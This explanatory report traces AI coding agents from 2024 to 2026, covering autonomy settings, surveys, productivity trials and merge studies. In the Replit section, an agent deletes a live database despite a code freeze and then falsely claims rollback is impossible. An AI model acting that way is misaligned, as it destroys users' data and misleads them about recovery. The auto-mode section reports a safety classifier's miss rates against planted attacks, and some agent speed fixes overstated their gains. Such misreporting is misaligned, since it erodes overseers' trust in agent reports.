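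Copilot's agent mode appeared on 6 February 2025 in a test version of VS Code, where developers had to switch it on (GitHub, 2025). An existing feature, Copilot Edits, changed only the files a developer had listed. *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) describes how the agent found the relevant files itself, ran commands, read the errors and kept correcting its work until the task was complete. According to the Visual Studio Code documentation, it waited for the developer's approval before each terminal command, and the developer could approve a tool once, for the session, for the project or permanently. GitHub said the agent could also infer tasks that the developer hadn't mentioned but the request required. This helps when a request is too brief, but it can also turn a small request into a large diff.

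On 19 May 2025 GitHub added a Copilot agent that worked in the background while the developer did something else. A developer assigned an issue to Copilot as they would to a colleague. Copilot started a virtual machine, copied the project there, and sent its changes to a draft pull request. It ran the tests and linter before sending its changes, according to GitHub (2025). The agent could write only to branches it had created, which kept its changes separate from the main code until they were merged. Its internet access was limited to a list of trusted sites, and the person who assigned the task could not give the approval a project required before merging. GitHub recommended the agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in projects with good tests. By late September every paying Copilot subscriber could use it, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025).

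| Product | What it could do without asking | What the developer saw | How to undo its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Workspace, April 2024 | Read the project; draft a specification, plan and code | Editable lists, then a diff | Edit an earlier stage or return to a previous state |
| Replit Agent, September 2024 | Set up the project, install packages, write and run code | A chat and the running app | Roll back, or forward again, through automatic checkpoints |
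| Cursor's agent, November 2024 | Choose files and edit them; run commands too in Yolo Mode | Changes marked inside the files | Return to a checkpoint |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Read and search files | Each proposed edit and command | Use the project's version history; later, restore saved copies |
| Copilot agent mode, February 2025 | Choose files and edit them | Edits and proposed commands | Undo the last file edit or a whole response |
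| Copilot coding agent, May 2025 | Edit and test in its own virtual machine | A draft pull request and a log | Close the pull request |

### One form field, four ways

Suppose a developer wants to add a phone number field to a website's sign-up form. This requires changing four files: the form, the server code that checks and saves the entry, a test, and a migration (a short script that adds a column to the database). The first attempt contains one mistake, which the test reveals. An intervention is any point at which the work stops until a person does or decides something.

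| Tool | What the person does | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Judges three suggestions in each of four files; runs the migration; runs the tests; fixes the mistake; reruns the tests | 16 |
| Chat | Asks; pastes four pieces of code; runs the migration; runs the tests; pastes the error into the chat; pastes the correction into the file; reruns the tests | 10 |
| Editor agent | Asks; approves the migration; approves the tests; approves the second test run; reviews the diff | 5 |
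| Background agent | Writes and assigns the issue; approves the project's automated checks; reviews the pull request | 3 |

The exact counts depend on these assumptions, and an editor agent that runs commands without asking needs only two interventions. But as the number of interventions falls, each one covers more code. A developer using autocomplete reads a line or two at a time, while someone reviewing a background agent's work has to understand all four files at once. If the project requires independent approval, the reviewer has to be a colleague who didn't write the issue.

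A developer who intervenes less often also has fewer chances to remember a detail left out of the request, for example that existing customers have no phone number on record. Many databases refuse to add a compulsory column to a table that already has rows unless the script specifies what to put in them. A developer writing the migration with autocomplete would probably think of this. An editor agent working on a copy of the database with some customers in it would get an error and have to choose between making the column optional and filling it with something. A background agent usually starts with an empty test database, where the migration works, so the problem may not surface until somebody runs it on real data.

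But the background agent can't damage the real data while it works, because it has no access to them. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself, and what the agent can access matters at least as much.

### Karpathy's leash

Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder who had explained AutoGPT's troubles in 2023, made the best-known case for partial autonomy in his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He praised Cursor's "autonomy slider", which let developers choose how much the AI did based on the difficulty of the task. One key completed the current line, other shortcuts changed a selected passage or a whole file, and the last one let the agent work on the entire project.

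He described the work as a cycle in which the AI generates and the person verifies, and said both should try to make the cycle as fast as possible. "We have to keep the AI on the leash", he said. A diff of 1,000 lines was no use to him, however quickly it arrived, because he still had to check it for bugs and security holes. He worked in small pieces and wrote precise prompts, since a vague prompt often produced something that failed his check, and he had to try again.

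Part of his caution came from his five years working on Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took him on a half-hour drive around Palo Alto without anyone having to touch the controls, and he concluded that self-driving cars were imminent. Twelve years later engineers were still working on them, so he worried about talk of 2025 as the year of agents and expected a "decade of agents". For now he wanted companies to build "less Iron Man robots and more Iron Man suits", meaning products that strengthen a person who stays in control.

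The trade-off he described can be expressed as a formula. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of its steps, a person checks it every *k* steps, and each check takes as long as *c* steps of work. Each mistake wastes an average of *k*/2 steps before the next check. The overhead per step, from checking and wasted work, is then *c*/*k* + *ek*/2, which is smallest when *k* = √(2*c*/*e*). If a check takes as long as ten steps and the agent errs on 5% of them, the best interval is 20 steps, and the overhead takes as long as the task itself. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best interval rises to 63 steps and the overhead falls to about a third of the task.

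The formula implies that an agent ten times as reliable should work only about three times as long between checks. It assumes that every check takes the same amount of time. If larger diffs take disproportionately longer to understand, as Karpathy's dislike of them suggests, the best interval is even shorter. This supports lengthening the interval in stages, and it fits Answer.AI's preference for Cursor over Devin a few months earlier, when agents failed far more often.

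### The deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's agent provided a more alarming reason to keep control. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent in a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his live production database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change.

Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's later messages, in which it wrote that it had "violated explicit instructions" and "panicked instead of thinking". When prompted, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. These messages spread widely, but they are poor evidence of why the incident happened, since a model asked for its motives writes a plausible answer without any record of them. The agent's false claim to Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back mattered more, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. In posts of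 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically. According to Fortune (2025), the company also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for discussing changes with the AI without risking a live project.

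Lemkin's freeze was just an instruction in the prompt, so it held only as long as the model followed it. Separate databases put the limit in the scaffold, where the model's output can't override it. Software teams ordinarily keep databases separate, and Lemkin wrote that his chief technical officer had taught him never to touch the production database. But Replit was selling to people who might have no such colleague and could not be expected to know that they needed a second database. It is reasonable to blame the company more for leaving this to them than for the model's mistake. Replit launched the next version, Agent 3, that September (Replit, 2025).

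### Karpathy lets go

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work". In *LLM Coding Notes*, a post dated 26 January 2026, Karpathy (2026) wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete and 20% with agents in November, and that the proportions had reversed in December. He called it the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. A month later he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted on 26 February. He credited better models that stayed coherent and persisted through long tasks.

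Other experienced programmers put the change at around the same time. Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) calls it the November 2025 inflection point. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on software writer Martin Fowler's website, mostly credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 running inside Claude Code. Its author had written code by hand for almost four decades and stopped in late 2025 without noticing. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 makes these accounts believable, though they all come from enthusiasts with a wide choice of projects.

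The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* presented Karpathy's January post as a dramatic reversal. That is fair for coding, but his complaints in October had been about agents in general, including their lack of a working memory and their trouble operating computers. He also still supervised the agents. In the post, copied on Hacker News (2026), he described working with a few Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and an editor on the right, where he read the code and made changes by hand. He advised anyone whose code mattered to watch the models "like a hawk". He wrote that they still built on wrong assumptions without checking and might produce 1,000 lines where 100 would do. These were much the same faults that had worried him in June, though they were now less frequent.

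Karpathy went further in a later interview with Sequoia, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected the agent, and that he had come to trust it more and more. That could mean the agent had stopped making mistakes he cared about, or that he had stopped looking for them. An outsider can't tell which from his account, and he may not be able to either.

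Developers who supervise agents more closely have reasons that better models won't remove. Addy Osmani, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, warns of "comprehension debt", which builds up when a team owns code that nobody in it understands. Osmani suspects that Karpathy's proportions apply more to new and personal projects than to old ones, where a change can break something its author has never seen. Karpathy admitted that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted in January, expected a split between people who want to get a product to its users and people who "get their meaning from the engineering itself". Someone in the second group might turn down even a perfect agent because it would do the work they value.

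### Ninety-seven per cent approved

Claude Code's permission prompts kept developers at their desks, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026. Some users turned the prompts off entirely with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Auto mode was a compromise in which a classifier checks the agent's actions. In August Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers.

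Anthropic argued that the approval prompts no longer worked as a check. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off, and about half of active terminal users had written rules that approved some commands in advance.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding exercise and, partway through, swapped the command in one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. As they got used to the prompts, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so having a person review what the classifier allowed would have added almost no protection.

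The testers weren't protecting their own work, and people may read more carefully when a live database is at stake. Anthropic also has an interest in customers running its agent for longer. Anthropic's data from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of the planted attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

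One result in the same data favours human control. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. A developer is likely to have opinions about the choices in a plan, but not about a repeated request to run the tests. GitHub Next had built Copilot Workspace around such choices, and the people who regretted losing it seem to have been right that planning deserved their attention.

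### Agents that run all night

By late 2026 the editors' agents could work for hours. GitHub (2026) described the February release of VS Code as making agents practical for longer and more complex tasks. Developers could type `/yolo` to approve everything in advance, and they could confine the agent's commands to a sandbox. They could correct the agent while it worked, or return to a checkpoint and try a different approach. They could also set their own code to run at fixed points in the agent's work, for example to block certain commands, a kind of limit that Lemkin's freeze had lacked.

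Developers could also run several agents at once. Cursor 2.0 introduced a screen for managing agents, each with a separate copy of the project or a remote machine so that they didn't overwrite one another's changes, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts Composer and multi-agent suite in Cursor 2.0*. By March 2026 most of the well-known coding agents supported subagents, helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job. Willison (2026) quotes an example in which one helper reproduces a fault in a browser, another finds the code responsible and a third writes the smallest possible fix. AutoGPT's helpers had been largely redundant, but the newer ones at least divide work that takes up a lot of a context window.

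Little now separates an assistant in the editor from an independent engineer like Devin. Copilot's background agent already worked much like Devin, using its own computer and opening a pull request at the end. Cognition, Devin's maker, moved into editors by buying Windsurf. In *Cognition's CEO on What Comes After Code*, an interview with Every after the purchase, Scott Wu predicted that for about three years developers would need one tool for hands-on coding and another for whole tasks they can delegate. In April 2026 Cognition put Devin inside the Windsurf editor, explaining that "Cloud agents do the work while you're not there."

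An agent's autonomy is now largely a setting that developers can change mid-task. Setups still differ in where the agent runs, what it can access and how much of the code a person reads before it goes live. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. It stopped at 5 a.m., and he was impressed to find three pull requests waiting, though he still had to review seven hours of the agent's work.

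## What surveys and trials found about developers and agents

Most reactions to AutoGPT, Devin and their successors came from people with a reason to post, such as a columnist, a critic of a video or an enthusiast who had just stopped writing code by hand. Surveys collect answers to the same questions from thousands of developers, and trials measure how long developers take to do their work. The best-known figures from both are easy to misread.

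### Stack Overflow's four surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year and began asking about AI tools in 2023. About 90,000 people took part that year, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023). The other figures below come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

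| Year | Responses | Use AI tools | Favourable view of them | Trust their accuracy | Use agents at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90,000 | 44% | 77% | 42% | Not asked |
| 2024 | About 65,000 | 62% | 72% | 43% | Not asked |
| 2025 | About 49,000 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 31% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | New question | 62% | New question | New question |

Use of AI tools rose by 35 percentage points in two years, but this is weak evidence about agents. In 2023, 83% of the developers who used AI tools used ChatGPT and 56% used GitHub Copilot. Developers counted as users whether they accepted one Copilot suggestion a month or pasted error messages into ChatGPT all day.

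Respondents to the Stack Overflow survey aren't a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so regular visitors are more likely to see it. The number of responses has also fallen by about two-thirds since 2023. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reported that 64% were visiting the site less for simple questions, now that chatbots answer them. Developers who have switched to AI most completely may therefore be the least likely to see the survey, which would make its recent figures for AI use too low.

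### Whether opinion really cooled

The 2025 results led to headlines about disillusionment. Favourable views of AI had fallen from 72% to 60%, and Stack Overflow (2025) reported that distrust of its accuracy had risen from 31% to 46%. Stack Overflow's chief executive called the growing lack of trust the key finding of the year.

Much of the drop probably comes from a change in who answered. In 2024, about 46,000 respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 45,873 people answered the question about favourability. About 37,600 used the tools, and 37,302 answered the question about trust. These counts suggest that Stack Overflow asked only current and prospective users for their opinion of AI tools, and only current users whether they trusted them. In 2025, each question drew about 33,000 answers, nearly as many as the question about use, so the sample now included people who had rejected AI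 tools.

This effect can be estimated by assuming that none of the 16.2% of respondents who neither used AI tools nor planned to in 2025 held a favourable view. In that case, 59.7 / 83.8, or 71%, of the users and planners did, compared with 72% the year before. The same calculation for trust, leaving out the 21.5% who didn't use the tools, gives 42%, compared with 43% the year before. Both results are upper limits, because a few non-users presumably liked or trusted AI. But people who refuse to use a tool seldom approve of it, so the real fall in favourability was probably closer to one point than to twelve.

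Non-users could account for the whole rise in distrust only if every one of them distrusted AI's accuracy. If two-thirds of them did, distrust among users would still have risen from 30% to about 40%. So users probably did become more wary, mostly people who had been undecided. Among respondents, 66% had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found debugging AI's code more time-consuming.

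Stack Overflow presented the 2026 results as a recovery, with 87% of respondents having some trust in AI's output compared with 31% a year earlier, but the two figures come from different questions. In 2026, Stack Overflow asked when people trusted AI. 48% said when they could easily verify the output, 16% said only for low-risk tasks, and 7% said for many tasks, including important decisions. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen either of the first two answers in 2026 without changing their mind.

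### Agents in the surveys

Stack Overflow first asked about agents in 2025, defining them as software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". About 31% of respondents used them at work, including 14% who used them daily. Another 17% planned to use them, 14% used AI only as a copilot or for autocomplete, and 38% had no plans to use agents. About two and a half times as many respondents used AI tools of any kind as used agents.

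Even the 31% may be too high, because some respondents may have counted ordinary chat as an agent, the same confusion over the word that Bent and Willison complained of. When Stack Overflow asked people who used or built agents which ready-made "agents, copilots or assistants" they had tried, 82% named ChatGPT and 68% GitHub Copilot. Only 4.7% named AutoGPT and 2.7% Devin, the products that had made agents famous, or roughly 390 and 225 people out of 8,323.

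In Stack Overflow's survey, 87% of respondents were worried about the accuracy of agents and 81% about security or privacy. Cost was a barrier for 53%, difficulty fitting agents into existing tools for 46%, and a company ban for 28%. Stack Overflow asked both users and non-users, and many evidently used agents despite their worries, though people often cite these figures as reasons for not using them.

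Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported on a smaller "pulse" survey of 1,100 people. By late April 2026, 59% were using agents, and 37% of all respondents used them every day. Sampling error was about three points, far less than the growth in use, but people who answer a short survey on agents may be more interested in them than people who answer a long, general one. Strong concern about accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and strong concern about security from 56% to 44%. Still, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from changing systems without approval.

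JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells a coding agent, found much higher use. In its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (JetBrains, 2026). Stack Overflow's pulse survey a few weeks earlier had found 50% weekly use. The short time between the surveys can't explain a gap of 40 points. JetBrains asked only professional developers and counted any coding agent, local or cloud-based, while Stack Overflow's pulse also reached students, researchers and executives. JetBrains weights its results to make them representative, but it acknowledged in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that its own customers might have been more likely to respond.

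Both companies' figures point in the same direction, and the later surveys also show which work developers are less willing to give to AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. An example of the risk to live systems came a year earlier, when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

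### Fast habits, slow opinions

Developers' use of AI tools changed much faster than their opinions of them. The share using agents nearly doubled in the ten months to April 2026. Karpathy and other experienced programmers say coding agents began to work well during that period, in late 2025. Over the four years in which AI tools went from a minority habit to a daily one, the share of developers with a favourable view stayed between 60% and 77%, and some of that variation came from changes in who answered the surveys.

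Stack Overflow's annual surveys can't isolate the effect of any one demonstration. The 2023 survey ran in May, about six weeks after AutoGPT appeared, and the 2024 survey ran in May and June, two months after Devin's launch, but Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) confirms that the company asked nothing about agents until 2025. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, OpenAI also closed plugins and opened the GPT Store, and most respondents gained another year's experience of ChatGPT's mistakes. Stack Overflow suggested that disappointing results might explain the five-point fall in favourability that year. That may be true, but the disappointment could have come from chat, autocomplete or anything else. Each survey also reached a different group of people. Isolating Devin's effect would have required questioning the same developers just before and just after 12 March 2024,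 and preferably comparing those who had watched the videos with those who hadn't.

### Slower, and sure they were faster

Surveys also depend on people knowing how much AI helps them. About 69% of the agent users in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey agreed that agents had increased their productivity. The same year, METR, the nonprofit that measured the time horizons, tested whether beliefs like this were accurate.

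Earlier experiments had mostly favoured AI. In one, developers using Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster than those without it, but this is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in the model's training data. In trials inside companies, developers with AI produced 14 to 51% more lines of code, commits or pull requests, but these counts can also rise when people write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces.

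In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed developers on real tasks that the developers had defined in advance. They paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the participants had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

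Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor's chat or agent mode with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

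The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers who forecast the result had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The 19% slowdown is an adjusted figure. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own predictions of difficulty. The result is still imprecise, because the data fit any slowdown between about 2% and 39%.

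The recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They were also idle a little more often. Yet they produced 47% more lines of code, relative to the predicted length of the tasks, when AI was allowed. Counting lines of code would therefore have suggested a large gain, even though the tools were slowing the developers down.

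The developers were free to ignore the AI, so the slowdown also means they often misjudged when it would help. Someone who judged this well should never lose much time by having the AI available.

### Objections to the trial

Most objections concern how far the result applies elsewhere, and METR raised several itself. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, including unwritten rules that a model did not know. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best. METR thought people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code might well gain a lot, and warned against concluding that AI tools were useless.

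Critics also pointed out that many participants were new to the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Domenic Denicola, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, could not use most outside AI coding tools at work and had practised only on weekend projects. METR found a similar slowdown among people who had used Cursor before, with no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. But with 16 people, the study could detect only large differences between groups, and 50 hours isn't long to learn a new way of working.

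The length of the tasks may have mattered more. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours, or for longer ones split into pieces. By the break-even rule for delegating, an agent has the least to offer on short tasks. But in early 2025 agents would often have failed at longer ones, as Answer.AI's staff had just found with Devin.

Another objection is that developers want more than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. A programmer may reasonably prefer to take 19% longer and finish less tired. This would explain why developers kept using the tools, but not why they thought the tools had made them faster.

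The trial gives good reason to doubt self-reported time savings, and later surveys add to the doubt. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year. The tools improved considerably in that year, so the fall probably reflects a change in people's expectations, or in who answered, more than a change in hours saved.

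### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. AI may still have slowed either group, since the plausible range ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

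METR (2026) published these numbers that February but warned readers not to rely on them, because developers had begun to avoid the half of the trial without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described skipping jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

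A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four, so the true saving is 34%. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of about 19%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by refusing. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken them. The first trial's timing method relied on developers doing one thing at a time.

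METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Many people overlooked that caveat, and *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts that had presented the abandoned experiment as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Developers who turned down paid work to keep using AI must value it highly, but the developers in the first trial had also valued their tools.

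Each of METR's planned replacements has a drawback. METR could run shorter, better-paid experiments so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would prevent developers from withholding any, but those tasks would be less realistic than their own work. It could also assign each person to use AI for every task or for none. This would prevent them from choosing between tasks, but the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up, and METR would need many more people to detect an effect. METR also intends to study records of how developers already work.

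### Whose pull requests get merged

When an agent proposes a change to an open-source project, anyone can see whether the maintainers merged it.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. They used a text filter, language models and their own reading to find 1,262 performance fixes by six agents among 71,677 agent pull requests in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes on which they reached a decision. In five projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, 41% of the agents' pull requests, nearly all by Devin, succeeded, compared with 80% of those by humans.

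Many of the human authors could merge their own work, so that gap doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of Devin's code. When the researchers left out pull requests that authors had merged themselves, the rates were similar, at 39% for agents and 35% for humans. The result covers only five projects and one type of task, but it is a good reason to distrust any comparison that ignores who decided to merge.

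An agent's reputation also affected whether maintainers accepted its fixes. They accepted about a third of the fixes from agents with little history in a project and 70% from those with a good history. The content of a fix made much less difference, and maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections.

Other researchers have found that maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than those of humans in the same popular projects, according to earlier comparisons summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Maintainers also merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' other pull requests. This second comparison is better evidence of a real gap than the raw rates because it removes differences in developers' skill and permission to merge. Common reasons for rejection were that reviewers abandoned the request, somebody had already made the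 same change, or the project no longer built or passed its tests.

The gap also depends on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares the odds of merging, meaning the number of pull requests merged for each one not merged. Claude's odds were about seven times Devin's and three and a half times Copilot's. If maintainers merged 50% of Devin's pull requests, for example, they would merge about 88% of Claude's. Claude, Copilot and Devin all did better in the last quarter of the period than in the first. These differences may not all come from the models. A developer who runs Claude Code usually watches it and tidies up before submitting, while Devin was designed to open pull requests on its own.

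Merging is also a weak test of quality. Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged fixes themselves. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. Of the 23 rejected fixes they managed to run, only six achieved the claimed speedup, so maintainers were screening out some of the weaker fixes.

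According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 71% of agents' pull requests received a recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by other agents. People therefore left a review on only about 30% of agents' pull requests, though they may have read others without commenting. When people did comment, about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans.

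### Who writes the code and who steers

The AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone, and in October 2026 two of them released figures that seem to conflict. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026).

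Anthropic's 90% is based on who produced the text, and Google's 88% on who had a part in the work. In the sign-up form example, the developer who wanted a phone number field writes an issue, a background agent changes all four files, and she tells it to make the new column optional before she merges the result. The change would count towards Anthropic's figure because the agent wrote every line, and towards Google's because she steered it. If both percentages applied to the same 100 changes, at least 78 would be both written by AI and steered by a person.

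Google's report contains both halves of this, since AI already wrote most of its production code, and so do Anthropic's figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers more than code, so it doesn't exactly match Google's measure. But it is much closer to the 12% of changes that Google's AI handled without help than to 90%.

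In its 2026 survey, JetBrains asked developers to divide their previous month's code into what agents had fully generated, what they had written with some AI assistance, and what they had written without any (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). These categories don't show how much developers steered the agents, because a developer might have corrected a fully generated file five times before accepting it.

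Anthropic also told investors that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. This doesn't measure how much faster its engineers work, because in METR's first trial AI increased both the lines of code and the time developers took. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers that the analytics company Faros AI collected. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

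Few other organisations come near Anthropic's figure. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits, or saved changes, on GitHub. That percentage covers only one agent and is many months old, and GitHub also hosts student exercises and abandoned hobby projects. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, have early access to its best models, work on the tool they use and have good reason to try it on each new task.
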